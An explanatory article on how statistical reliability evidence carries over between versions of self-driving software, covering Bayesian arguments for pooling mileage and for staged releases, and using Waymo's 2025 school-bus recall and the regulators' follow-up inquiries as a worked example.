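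In 2019, Zhao and colleagues suggested one argument for pooling records across versions: a simple safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate low and steady while the learned software changes. They call this a first approximation, because each change also alters the failures that the subsystem has to catch. In their view, roughly constant crash rates in the past do not justify assuming that the rates will stay constant.

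Another approach is to extrapolate the trend from version to version. The same study fitted several models of improving reliability to 51 months of data on safety drivers' takeovers from Waymo's software. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for safety claims. As the software improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers may become rarer partly because drivers have stopped noticing problems.

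A more cautious way to reuse the old record is to argue that the new version is no worse. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles the new version would still need under this argument if the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

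The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed when starting afresh with the original prior. In this calculation, the engineers claim 90% confidence in the old version's design but make no separate claim about the new version's. If the same design evidence applies to both, they should say so, and the number of miles required will fall.

A longer record for the old version can also increase the requirement for the new one. In the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is bad. A very long clean record makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect, so the engineers' small initial doubt about the update grows. The same mathematics applies when a car moves from one city to another, assuming the new roads are no harder for it.

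The engineers also have to show that the new version is no more prone to the failure in question. An update could reduce crashes overall and still introduce a new mistake around ambulances. Rerunning old tests on the new version can support the argument, but only for the situations those tests cover.

### Letting each safe period justify a larger one

In a staged release, a developer puts a new version into a few cars, watches them, and expands the fleet if nothing goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe a conservative Bayesian version of this by Bishop and colleagues (2022), called *confidence bootstrapping*. At each stage, the developer calculates a lower bound on the chance of operating for the next limited period without a failure, and expands only as far as that bound allows.

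Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new version is so safe that its failures over the whole release are negligible. If it is not, its failure rate *x* could be anything. After *n* clean miles, the chance that the next *m* miles are also clean is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *x*)ⁿ].

Before any driving, the probability of completing a period without failure could be as low as 90%. After one failure-free period of any length, the probability is at least 97.4% for another period of the same length and at least 92.7% for one ten times as long. The developer can therefore be more confident of avoiding failure while doubling the total mileage than while multiplying it by eleven.

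Releasing a new version in stages helps when the version is bad, because it will often fail while it is in only a few cars, and the developer can withdraw it. Staging does not make the version itself safer, and the chance that it gets through the entire release without a failure is at least 90% with or without stages. Staging works only if the software stays the same from stage to stage, later stages involve the same kinds of driving, and failures come to light before the next expansion. A developer that opens a new city or adds freeways halfway through has to treat the new conditions as a fresh start or justify carrying the record over. The developer also needs enough prior confidence to put the first few cars on the road.

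### The school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how an update can undermine an old record. According to the company's December 2025 recall filing with NHTSA, its cars had long had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because the software determined that it was in the bus's way, while children might still be crossing. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with that release.

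The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. Counting those miles as evidence for the August release would have meant assuming that a change in prediction did not affect how the cars behaved around buses. The older record may also include failures around buses, since NHTSA thought other similar incidents were very likely given how far the cars had driven. The timing does not show whether the update was responsible, because the release coincided with the start of the school year, when school buses return to the roads. The best evidence that the update was responsible is the mechanism Waymo's engineers identified.

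Most of the fleet received the release only in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Starting with a small number of cars may have given little warning, since they would meet few stopped school buses, especially before term began. Waymo also introduced the fix in stages, between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, about one every four days across the fleet. If a tenth of the cars had received an update that changed nothing, those cars would be expected to receive a citation only about every six weeks. Twelve days without a citation from them would therefore be almost no evidence that the fix worked, although Waymo's own monitoring could also detect cases that never led to a citation.

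Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles and reported no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, this time apparently for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigators have not yet determined the cause. If the assistant's answer led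 the car to proceed, a fix to the earlier software fault could have worked perfectly without preventing this incident. A reliability claim for the service therefore has to cover the remote staff as well as the software.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a completed recall solved the problem, so opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the incidents that happened after it, which are most of the incidents NHTSA has identified.

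That most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the periods differ in length. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, whereas the cars had driven through about nine months of school terms with the fix by the time the query opened. Even if the fix had cut the rate of incidents by three-quarters, slightly more than half would still have come after it. Greater attention from schools and regulators may also have led to more reports. Still, a complete fix for this behaviour should have left few incidents, unless they had other causes.

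*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports the claim about citations. That claim is compatible with the regulator's statement, because the later incidents could have happened mainly between November and March.

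If the claim is accurate, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement, because at the autumn 2025 rate there would have been roughly 30 citations during the school terms since March. But the number of citations also depends on how often bus cameras and police catch a violation, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Calculating a violation rate for each software version would require the number of violations and the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate those rates.
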